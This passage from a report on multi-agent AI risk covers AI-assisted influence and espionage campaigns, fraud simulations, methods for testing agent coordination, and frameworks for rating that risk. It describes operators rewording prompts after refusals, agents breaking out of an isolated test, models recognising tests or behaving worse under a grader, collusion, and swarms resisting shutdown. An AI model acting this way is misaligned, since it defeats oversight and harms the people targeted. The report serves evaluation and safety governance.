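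The real operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 were large but much cruder. A company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at voters in Malaysia. The operators' own software recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into real communities. When Claude refused some requests, the operators reworded them and carried on.

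Another network had about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 accounts that commented on them. Its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, a sign of coordination that a swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would avoid. In both operations, AI helped write the content or build the tools, but a central system controlled the accounts. There is little sign that the personas adjusted to one another.

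In the clearest cases of AI-written propaganda reaching an audience, people working for Russian state media used Claude, without a swarm of agents, to produce articles and broadcast text that went out through established outlets. So far, access to a real audience seems to have mattered more than the number of fake personas. This evidence is biased towards failures, though, because a network that blended in well would be harder to find. It also covers only reach, since nobody measured whether any of these operations changed how people voted.

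### How far the simulation predicts real harm

The fraud simulation and the espionage campaign complement each other, since the simulation has a comparison group and the campaign has real victims.

| | Fraud simulation | GTG-1002 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied by people** | Goal, accounts and first posts | Goal, targets, attack software, false cover story and approvals |
| **Arrangement of agents** | Ten peers with a private channel | An orchestrator with subagents |
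| **Supplied by coordination** | Shared information and false endorsements | Parallel work and a hidden purpose |
| **Targets** | 100 simulated users | Roughly 30 real organisations |
| **Success** | 41% of users defrauded (DeepSeek-R1) | "A handful" of intrusions |
| **Without coordination** | 17% of users defrauded | Unknown |

The people behind GTG-1002 contributed far more than the researchers who gave ten agents a goal and no further direction. This difference may explain why Liu and colleagues could conclude in February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, that the threat from autonomous high-level cyberattacks was still low. Liu and colleagues tested whether models could complete difficult attacks autonomously, whereas GTG-1002 needed only agents that could do most of the steps and people who could do the rest. A test without human help can therefore underestimate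 what a group of agents can do under human direction.

The campaign doesn't show whether the fraud figures are realistic, because breaking into a network requires different skills from persuading someone to send money. The figures also depend heavily on which model simulates the users. Switching to a stronger model reduced the damage from 11% to 1%, and nobody has shown which of those models, if any, is as gullible as a real person. Simulated users also have no savings to lose and no bank that might question the payment. The population rate counts every victim equally, whether the loss is $10 or $10,000.

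The meaning of the population rate also changes with the size of the population. Ren and colleagues put ten DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters among 100, 200 and 500 users, and the rate fell from 12% to 7.5% and then to 1.4%. The number of victims rose from 12 to 15 and then fell to 7, so with 200 users each person was safer than with 100, but more people were defrauded. Someone estimating total losses should use the number of victims and the money they lost, since the percentage alone could be misleading.

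The influence campaigns also suggest that activity in a simulation may be a poor measure of real harm. In the simulation, frequent posting and commenting put fraudulent posts in front of more users, so activity could lead fairly directly to harm. The Malaysian operation was very active too, but apparently had little effect on real communities. Real platforms remove fake accounts, and users can ignore them.

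The 41% should therefore not go into an estimate of real losses. The comparison between 41% and 17% is more useful because both groups faced the same simulated victims. It is good evidence that a private channel can help fraudsters, but the size of the advantage could differ considerably with human victims or a model other than DeepSeek-R1.

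## How to test coordination in a controlled setting

The fraud simulation measured what a private channel added, but not whether one agent with ten accounts could have done as much. Anthropic's search for software flaws used separate agents, but they worked on different parts of the code. Researchers can avoid such gaps by planning every comparison in advance. They also need more runs than many published experiments used, because a group of agents that influence one another counts as one observation.

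### From a stated harm to a repeated run

A test has six steps: state the harm, build an isolated environment, choose the channels, run the group alongside comparison groups, score the outcomes, and repeat.

An outcome such as "agents copy the customer file of a simulated company within six hours" is specific enough for two people who look at the same run to agree on whether it happened, whereas "agents collude" is too vague to score. Researchers should also decide in advance which resources to match across the comparison groups. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Researchers can rarely match all six, because agents that work in parallel finish sooner than a single agent with the same number of tokens. If they choose what to match after seeing the results, they can pick whichever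 resource makes the group of agents look best.

The test environment must isolate agents from real systems and runs from one another. In July, OpenAI's agents found each other through a software store that many runs shared, and agents at AISI did so through GitHub. Each run therefore needs its own copy of any service that runs would otherwise share. Leaks between runs also undermine the statistics, because groups that exchange information can't be counted as independent samples.

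*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises simulating the agents' communication systems and safeguards as well as their surroundings. It also recommends configuring the agents exactly as an organisation will deploy them, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent.

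Researchers should list and log every way one agent's output can reach another, including shared files and public prices. They can also add a channel themselves. *Colosseum* (2026) describes tests in which some agents get a secret channel but no instruction to collude. Because the researchers decide when the channel exists, they can attribute a change in behaviour to it.

Scoring what happened in the environment is more reliable than scoring what the agents wrote. Agents can discuss collusion and then fail at it, or collude by watching prices without exchanging messages. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI judge was not enough to detect collusion reliably in *Colosseum*. *Colosseum* also had to measure regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available.

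Adding more AI judges helps less when they make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on a text-classification task and found their errors so similar that the panel was worth about two independent judges. Where scoring requires an AI judge, Reid and colleagues advise comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of runs, and repeating the comparison whenever the system changes.

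Tests should also score coordination separately from success. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the group as a whole had guessed too high or too low. Their behaviour settled into a stable joint pattern only when they had instructions to think about the other agents. Performance improved only when agents shared a direction and also took different roles, so a group can be well aligned and still do badly.

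### Four comparisons

Each comparison answers a different question about the group.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with the group's whole budget | Whether the task needed a group |
| Independent agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment | Whether agents gained anything by affecting one another |
| The same group with its channel removed | How much that channel added |
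| One agent with all the information | Whether the task was too hard, or the group failed to pool what it knew |

After a channel is removed, agents may still coordinate through something public, such as the price list in Anthropic's pricing game. Comparing only the groups with and without the channel would then understate the effect of coordination. Agents in separate copies of the environment cannot affect one another, so they provide a baseline without coordination. In pricing experiments, the competitive profit in the collusion index serves as this baseline.

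Agents without a channel also tend to read and write less, which can itself change their behaviour. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had groups of eight copies of a model hold 30 rounds of conversation about dividing a budget. Before and after, the agents answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted by 0.92 points more than those of agents given the same briefing but no conversation.

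In another condition, agents wrote just as often but only to themselves, and their answers shifted 0.69 points more than those of agents given only a briefing. So about three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation appeared without a partner, and the rest could be due to chance. A second scenario gave almost the same result. Agents in a group without a shared forum should therefore get private notebooks and as many turns as agents who have the forum.

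### Calculating the gain

The coordination gain is the difference between two success rates on the same budget:

G = P(group) − P(separate).

P is the share of runs in which the harm occurs. A run with separate agents counts if at least one of them causes the harm.

In a hypothetical example, a simulated company has ten machines, three of which each hold part of the password to a customer file. Ten agents each start with a login for one machine and can try to get into the others. Researchers run each arrangement 100 times, with 20 million tokens per run.

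| Arrangement | Runs in which agents copied the file |
|---|---|
| Ten agents with a forum | 48% |
| The same ten agents without the forum | 20% |
| Ten agents in separate copies of the network | 12% |
| One agent with logins for all ten machines | 30% |
| One agent that starts with the whole password | 90% |

The gain is 48 − 12 = 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24 to 48. The forum accounts for 28 of those points (48 − 20). The other 8 might come from traces that agents left on the shared network, such as a file one agent had unlocked, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

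An attacker deciding whether to use a group would care more about its 18-point lead over a single agent. A tight deadline would probably widen that lead, because one agent has to search the machines one after another. The last row shows that the task is easy for an agent that has the whole password, so most of the group's failures came from not bringing the parts together.

Matching the budget takes some arithmetic, because agents in a discussion also spend tokens on reading. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the others' latest messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts would cost the same:

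k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that goes on writing the answer. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this gives 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 23. A fair comparison for that debate is 23 separate attempts, although only five agents took part.

A positive gain does not prove that agents used one another's information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a hidden-profile test with four possible answers to groups of five agents running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Groups that debated were right 18.2% of the time, a gain of 17 points over the 1.0% for a vote among separate agents on almost the same budget. But random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

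In a further comparison, the researcher replaced each message with one about a different problem. Groups that received these messages were right 24.8% of the time, more often than groups that received real ones, though they used 48% more tokens. In this test, anything that made the agents drop their first, wrong answer seems to have produced the gain. Without the comparisons to irrelevant messages and to the agent with all the evidence, the gain would have looked like successful teamwork.

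### What to vary

A result from one set-up may not hold in another. The features most worth varying are group size, the mix of models, incentives, instructions, memory and hierarchy.

Larger groups have more agents to do the work but also far more pairs of agents to coordinate. A group of 10 has 45 pairs, and a group of 80 has 3,160. Hierarchy may therefore matter more in large groups, although putting one agent in charge made little difference when Anthropic's agents built games.

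When a game ends affects the models' incentives to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 kinds of game. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. An experimenter who stopped the game after nine rounds without warning the models would have missed this change.

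Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments showed that a few words in the instructions can matter a lot. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording prompts without changing their meaning. If the outcome changes a lot, the result may reflect the wording as much as the model.

To study memory, researchers can save a run and continue it under different conditions. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model in which two agents had begun to collude, then continued each one in several ways, for example with a new partner. All the continuations of a history had the same sequence of tasks. Starting from the same history removes differences in how the collusion began, though the models' random sampling can still make the continuations differ.

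Testing every combination of features can take thousands of runs. Six features with two settings each make 64 combinations, or 6,400 runs at 100 runs per combination. Starting from a realistic set-up and changing one or two features at a time takes fewer runs, but it can miss effects that appear only in a particular combination, such as a long memory in a large group. Matching each group with agents working alone also helps. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed, each run once with agents working alone and once on each of three communication networks, so every group had a solo counterpart with the same starting opinions.

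### With and without an instruction to coordinate

In a capability test, researchers tell the agents to coordinate, explain the communication channel and remove anything that might hinder them. In a propensity test, they give the agents an ordinary goal and do not mention coordination. The fraud simulation was a capability test because researchers instructed the fraudster agents to defraud people. *Colosseum* includes both kinds of test.

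Incentives fall somewhere between an order and no instruction. ODCV-Bench, a test by Li and colleagues, gives single agents either an explicit order to achieve a result or only pressure from a performance target. Some models behaved worse under the target alone. Researchers therefore can't assume that agents will behave worst when ordered to misbehave, and a propensity test should include ordinary business pressure. It should also include some tasks with no honest solution, since most July agents used their message board to discuss impossible tasks.

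Researchers also need the capability test to interpret a clean propensity test. Suppose no group fixes prices without instructions. If groups told to fix prices succeed 90% of the time, the clean result is evidence about the agents' inclinations. If those groups also fail, the agents may have been unable to do it, and the next model might be able to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a similar check, which few developers report. In this check, called a positive control, testers try their procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous ability.

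### How many groups are enough

Suppose 45 agents share a forum and 40 of them join an attack. It would be wrong to treat this as 40 separate decisions, since one persuasive post may have caused most of them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing connected responses as though they came from independent participants. The formula that converts correlated forecasters into independent ones works here too. With 45 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is

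45 / (1 + 44 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 among repeated judgements by the same model, without any conversation between copies, so a correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. At 0.93, 45 agents would provide barely more evidence than one. The simplest solution is to give each group one score and count groups rather than agents, as Zheng and colleagues do.

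Comparing two arrangements takes more groups than many experiments have used. With three groups in each, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between the arrangements, so every group in one arrangement would outperform every group in the other by chance one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 20%, researchers need about 80 groups per arrangement. If the rates are 40% and 30%, they need about 350 per arrangement.

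A result of zero also has a margin of error. If the true rate of collusion is p, the chance that none of n independent groups colludes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. If none of 120 groups colludes, the bound is about 2.5%. At that rate, an operator with a million groups would see 25,000 cases. If each group had three agents, a researcher who counted all 360 agents as independent would report a bound of 0.8%, which is much too low.

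The 120 groups may not be fully independent either. If they cover 12 scenarios with ten runs each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the same formula gives an effective sample size of about 63, and the bound rises to nearly 5%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in this way is only an approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

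*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the usual correction for clustered results, which is to widen the margins of error. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cautions that the widened margins are still too narrow when there are few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation within clusters precisely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Adding scenarios to a coordination test is therefore better than repeating the same few.

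Ruling out rare behaviour this way takes a lot of compute. To show that fewer than one group in 1,000 colludes, researchers need about 3,000 runs without collusion. If each run used 27 million tokens, as Anthropic's largest flaw search did, the test would take about 81 billion tokens.

Testers can use fewer runs if their procedure better separates safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose a temptation makes 90% of dangerous models collude but only 10% of safe ones. A single clean run is then nine times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the same temptation made 85% of safe models collude, even five clean runs would be weaker evidence of safety than that single run. Kaur concludes that testers should report how well a procedure separates safe models from dangerous ones, as well as how often it elicits collusion. Measuring this separation requires models that testers already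 know to be safe or dangerous, and there are hardly any for group behaviour.

### Agents that recognise the test

Statistics cannot correct for agents that behave differently in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. It may have recognised the test more often, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

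Groups may be more vulnerable to this problem, since one agent that suspects a test can tell the rest. If each of 45 agents independently had a 9% chance of remarking on the test, at least one would do so in about 99% of runs. Copies of one model are not independent, so the real rate would be lower, but it could still be well above 9%. Nobody seems to have measured how such a remark spreads through a group.

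Agents that recognise a test can distort its results in either direction. An agent might behave well to pass a propensity test or hide its skill in a capability test. In July, agents that believed a grader was checking their work behaved worse because of it. Deleting remarks about testing from the agents' reasoning does not reliably fix this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on their answers. Running a realistic version of the test alongside an obviously artificial one is more useful. If collusion is much rarer in the artificial version, good behaviour there is weak evidence of how the agents would behave in real use.

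### Simulated people, copies and missing safeguards

A fraud test with real victims would be unethical, so simulated users are a convenient substitute. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, and found that the simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, and less likely to push back when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users who rarely object would probably make fraud look too easy. Researchers could check this by having volunteers take part in a harmless version, with play money and a full explanation afterwards.

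Tests often use copies of one model, while real markets and networks will mix different models. Affonso found that rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 25 models differed little in games where players only had to coordinate. A model can also behave differently with other models than with its own copies. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their copies, but when they played a small model that defected, both sides ended up defecting. A test with copies would have missed that conflict. In a market, such a test might also overstate the strength of a cartel that one uncooperative seller would break.

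Safeguards are easier to deal with because researchers can run the test both with and without them. Testing only without safeguards leaves it unclear how the agents would behave in ordinary use, as in the July incident. If researchers test only a well-guarded product, they won't learn what the agents could do if someone stole the model or got around its restrictions.

### From simulation to real use

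Because no single test is realistic enough, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, isolated tests with realistic constraints, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. The evidence from each stage should agree with the evidence from the stage before. If agents that never colluded in simulation start colluding in an isolated copy of the company's network, the company should find out why before going further.

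Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor to allow for what the simulation leaves out. With a factor of 4, a rate of 2% becomes 8%. A rate of zero stays zero whatever the factor, so it would be better to multiply the upper bound. For 120 groups with no failures, that would give 4 × 2.5% = 10%. The factor is a judgement, and they offer no measurements to base it on.

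This staged approach suits the systems it was written for, in which one organisation controls all the agents and the main worry is unreliable work. It is less suitable for testing for severe harms. Nobody should run a pilot to see whether agents will attack a hospital, so the evidence for such harms has to come from the first two stages. The approach also relies on isolated tests being safe, but the July break-in began in one. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise the agents less.

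Most existing tests stop early in this sequence. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents published up to March 2026, nine of which focused on risks from groups of agents. All nine used isolated environments and gave agents a fixed set of tools, whereas the July agents could write their own programs and look for new routes. None of the nine tested how errors cascade between agents or how coordination develops over long periods in systems like those that companies run.

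A good result on one benchmark is also weak evidence of a good result on another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the 40 benchmarks and found no agreement among the four safety rankings. Grok 4.20 was the worst at refusing harmful tasks but the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. The benchmarks measure different things, which is a reason not to treat a low rate of price-fixing as evidence that agents won't join a break-in.

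Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard that includes the agents' level of authority, the realism of the environment, the severity of the harm, and the variation between runs. These requirements are sensible, but they do not include a comparison with a single agent on the same budget. A multi-agent benchmark could therefore meet the standard without showing whether coordination contributed to the harm it measured.

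## From test results to a risk rating

A test can show that a forum raises a group's success rate by 28 percentage points, but someone still has to decide what level of risk that gain represents. AI developers have written rules for such decisions, but most are rules for rating a model by area of harm and don't specify how to count what a group of agents can do.

### How current frameworks treat coordination

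OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas in which a model could do severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced in August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the three areas. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

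Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers similar areas, reporting tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and "high-stakes misalignment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels in the same section for AI research and for stealth and situational awareness (how well a model understands its own circumstances). Under schemes like these, a swarm that escapes from a test would presumably count as misalignment or loss of control, and a swarm directed by a criminal as cyber offence.

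The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming coordination. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. But the risks every signatory must assess are the four in OpenAI's governance framework. The code therefore treats collusion as a cause of harm and does not give it a risk level of its own.

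Two frameworks for organisations that deploy agents deal with groups more directly. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes one of them, Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Its capabilities include agent delegation, which the paper defines as the ability "to assign subtasks to other agents and coordinate their activities". That definition fits an orchestrator better than a swarm. The framework treats the way agents are connected as a separate source of risk.

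An organisation that follows the framework scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and has to manage only those that reach a minimum on both. In one of Khoo and colleagues' examples, the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which cuts a list of 38 risks to 10. A joint attack with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would be excluded. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with the top impact score, whatever its likelihood.

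*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much freedom it has and whether people can undo its actions. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high tier. A multi-agent system gets "the highest tier among all of its agents", because a risky agent's effects can spread to safer ones.

That rule handles a group with one dangerous member, but a group can also be more dangerous than any of its members. If three agents each hold a harmless third of a password, the highest individual tier doesn't reflect what they can open together. The framework includes a question about whether a system needs multi-agent coordination, but the answer affects only the recommended controls, not the tier. One dimension gives the top score to an agent that "orchestrates agent fleets", while each member of a swarm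 could count as a standalone agent and score 1. A swarm could then get a lower tier than an orchestrated team, even though the swarm may be harder to oversee. The highest individual tier would work better as a minimum, with testers able to raise the group's tier above it.

### Multi-agent tests in the 2026 system cards

The card for Claude Opus 5 lists "multi-agent orchestration" alongside searching for information among the capabilities Anthropic tested. A score on useful work doesn't show whether agents would join an attack or how much a group of them would add to it.

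OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September, after the Cooperative AI Foundation had counted only two exceptions to single-agent testing. Its section on "unintended agent-to-agent communication" has two tests, one on proactive searches and the other on engagement with messages from outside agents. These tests are much closer to what went wrong in July, but they measure whether an agent makes contact, an early step towards coordination, rather than what a group achieves afterwards. OpenAI puts them in its chapter on alignment rather than the one on preparedness, which covers capability levels.

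Developers have begun to test how well agents work together and whether they seek each other out. To rate the risk of a particular harm, they would also need to measure how much coordination increases the agents' ability to cause it.

### Should coordination have its own threshold?

One practical reason for a separate threshold is that developers test what their frameworks require, so a threshold for coordination would make them test agents in groups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

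Coordination meets some of these conditions better than others. After July, it is clearly plausible. Researchers can measure it, though they have rarely done so for attacks. Its severity is harder to state because it depends entirely on what the group does. For now, coordination seems to belong among OpenAI's research categories, the emerging risks that OpenAI does not yet understand or test well enough. These already include autonomous replication, another general ability that becomes harmful only through how an AI system uses it.

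A threshold based only on how well agents work together would also flag useful systems. The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in just over a day would have exceeded almost any such threshold. A better threshold would refer to harmful tasks, or to coordination that nobody asked for.

Another approach is to keep the existing areas and raise a model's rating within them. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, describes a method that could work here. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, plot the success rate at each difficulty, and note where the curve falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%. Suppose a single agent reaches that rate at difficulty 6 and a coordinating group with the same budget reaches it at difficulty 8. The developer would then use 8 for the model's cyber rating. Irregular also notes that an attack usually needs one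 of several combinations of skills, so a system with any one of them poses the risk. A group whose members each have part of the required skills is one more such combination.

This approach avoids counting the same cyberattack twice, but it has two gaps. First, some harms fall outside every risk area. A cartel of pricing agents involves no hacking, weapons or AI research, and it need not involve loss of control if the sellers are content with their profits. Second, a rating cannot rise above the top level. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and no gain from coordination can raise that rating. Two models could both be Critical even if one is far more dangerous in groups, so developers should publish the size of the gain from coordination as well as the level.

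A third view is that coordination belongs to the deployed system, so nobody can rate a model for it in isolation. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, each with less common governance than the last: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. An organisation has fewer controls at each step. For example, a company can close its own agents' forum but not a public website where they meet other people's agents. The same model could therefore deserve a low rating inside an insurer's claims department and a high one in an open marketplace. The Shanghai laboratory gave a similar reason for setting no threshold for collusion.

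Some of the numbers needed for such a rating can only come from outside the developer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for standard agent IDs, tests of interacting agents, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. IDs could help count the agents that share an environment, and incident reports could show how often those agents do harm there. AI Frontiers describes a related proposal for "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release.

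Waiting for this information is a problem because a developer has to decide on a release before most deployments exist. The research model behind most of the July attack had not been released. Its "deployed system" was OpenAI's own test environment, which needed a rating as much as any product did.

Raising ratings in the existing areas seems the best default, because it ties coordination to a particular harm. It works only if developers are required to test groups of agents in those areas, and that requirement is the most convincing part of the case for a separate threshold. A new area makes sense for harms that fit nowhere else, such as cartels. Developers can address the argument about deployment by attaching conditions to a model's rating. For example, they might rate a model moderate if one organisation controls all the agents, and high if the agents can reach public forums.

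### What a test result leaves out

Turning a success rate into a risk level requires answering several other questions. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend tracing the causal path from a model's characteristics to the harm. For a break-in, the steps might be finding a channel, stealing a password, entering a server and copying its data. Coordination may matter at only one of these steps. If agents working separately can do everything except combine three parts of a password, coordination adds risk at that step, and a defender could remove the added risk there.

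The next step is to estimate how much the group adds to what attackers can already do. This differs from the coordination gain, which compares the group with separate agents. Suppose separate agents succeed in 12% of attempts at some fraud, a group of agents in 48%, and a human gang in 45%. Coordination makes the agents much more successful, but the group's success rate is only 3 percentage points higher than the gang's. The group could still increase the total harm if it costs a hundredth as much as the gang, because criminals could then make far more attempts.

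Propensity, exposure and safeguards determine how often the harm occurs. Let N be the number of runs a year in which a group has the access it needs, a the share of those runs in which it attempts the harm, s its success rate if nothing stops it, and b the share of attempts that safeguards block. The expected number of harmful events a year is

λ = N × a × s × (1 − b),

and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−λ). When a criminal directs the group, a is the share of runs in which someone orders the harm and the agents comply. A developer should measure b with testers who actively try to get past the safeguards, since a monitor that stops careless agents may miss careful ones.

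Caputo and colleagues prefer numerical estimates where they think the data allow them, as in cybersecurity. For harms such as loss of control, where estimates would be little more than guesses, they suggest scenarios instead. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. In a rogue swarm scenario, agents might leave each other notes at a low tier, jointly get round a restriction at a higher one, and resist shutdown at the top.

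### A ladder of evidence

The ladder below is an illustration created for this reference, and no organisation uses it. It rates how much coordination adds to one named harm. Each level from "high" upwards also requires the evidence for the level below it.

| Level | Minimum evidence | What would lower the rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Groups told to cause the harm do no better than separate agents on the same budget, in a test known to detect such gains | Already the lowest level; a new model or channel calls for a new test |
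| **Moderate** | Repeated tests show a gain towards a serious harm | A fairer comparison in which the gain disappears |
| **High** | In a realistic setting with the necessary access, groups attempt the harm unprompted or obey an order to cause it | Removing the access, or adding safeguards that skilled testers cannot get past |
| **Critical** | The harm is catastrophic, groups have completed every step towards it in isolated tests or real incidents, and separate agents with the same budget and deadline fail at one of the steps | Reliably blocking one of the steps |

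An untested system should be labeled "unknown" rather than given a rating on this scale. If a developer could record it as low risk, the easiest way to get a good rating would be to run no tests. "Unknown" is also more accurate, and it lets customers and regulators know that they should ask for evidence.

Because the ladder requires a comparison group, the July attack, which has none, would not justify even a moderate rating for coordination, although it would justify a high one for the agents' hacking skills. If that seems unacceptable, a real incident could substitute for the comparison until someone runs it, but this would sometimes attribute to coordination what a single agent could have done.

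### Rating an invented system

Suppose a company sells teams of ten agents that maintain clients' computer networks. It wants to know how likely a team is to steal a client's customer file, which would cost about $20 million. Its testers have four results:

- Teams told to steal the file succeed in 48% of runs with a forum, and separate agents succeed in 12%, as in the earlier password example.
- Teams with only an ordinary job and a deadline try to steal the file in 2 of 1,000 runs.
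- The company expects 1,000 runs a year on networks where such a theft is possible.
- A monitor stops 90% of attempts, including attempts that testers designed to evade it.

The expected number of thefts is 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.096 a year, so the chance of at least one is about 9%. Human intruders might steal the same files, but that would not prevent any theft by agents, so nothing needs to be subtracted from this estimate. In the grid at the start of this report, a serious harm is rated moderate if its yearly chance is between one in a thousand and one in ten, and high if the chance is above one in ten. The table repeats the calculation under less favourable assumptions, and for separate agents that attempt the theft equally often.

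| | Team with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Best estimates** | 9%, moderate | 2%, moderate |
| **Attempts at the top of their margin of error (0.72% of runs)** | 29%, high | 8%, moderate |
| **No working monitor** | 62%, high | 21%, high |

On the best estimates, coordination nearly quadruples the chance of a theft but doesn't change the risk rating. However, the testers saw only two attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be 0.72%. At that rate, the risk is high for the team and moderate for separate agents, so the difference in rating is due to coordination. Without the monitor, the risk is high for both, and the agents' individual skills are enough to explain the rating.

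A cautious company would rate the team high. The ladder allows this if the tests were realistic, because the testers measured a gain and saw unprompted attempts. Closing the forum would not be enough to lower the rating, because agents without a forum in the password example still succeeded in 20% of runs on a shared network, which gives a cautious estimate of 13%. Improving the monitor to stop 97% of attempts would bring the estimate just below 10% and lower the rating to moderate.

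All of these figures assume that the runs are independent. If every team read the same code library, and a line in it triggered an attempt in all 1,000 runs, about 48 thefts would succeed with the monitor working as measured. They would cost $960 million, just short of the $1 billion at which the grid's catastrophic column might begin. But a monitor that missed one attempt might well miss the rest, in which case 480 thefts would succeed and cost $9.6 billion. Such a harm is critical on the grid even if its yearly chance is only one in a thousand. None of the four test results helps to estimate that chance, so the testers would have to search for shared triggers separately.

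### The cost of rating too low or too high

A rating that is too low can leave safeguards switched off. Constantin reports, from an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company was not monitoring the research model in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. Harm from too low a rating is also hard to undo, since nobody can take back stolen data or a published exploit.

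Safeguards take computing and time, so rating a system too high can waste both. OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token during training and use, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing required. The company also paused training for about two weeks. A high rating can also keep useful teams of agents from people who would use them to repair software or check proofs. Caputo and colleagues want risk managers to weigh such benefits, but admit that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them properly with the risks. And if most models end up in the top tier, the rating no longer helps anyone decide which models to examine first.

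A simple rule compares these costs. If a precaution costs c, the harm would cost L, and the precaution removes a share e of the risk, then the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the harm is above

c / (e × L).

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing, and monitoring would cost another $20 million but cut the risk of a $1 billion loss by 90%. Monitoring pays for itself if the chance of that loss without it is above about 2.2%. It can therefore be worthwhile even when the harm is unlikely, which is why a missed danger usually deserves more weight than a false alarm.

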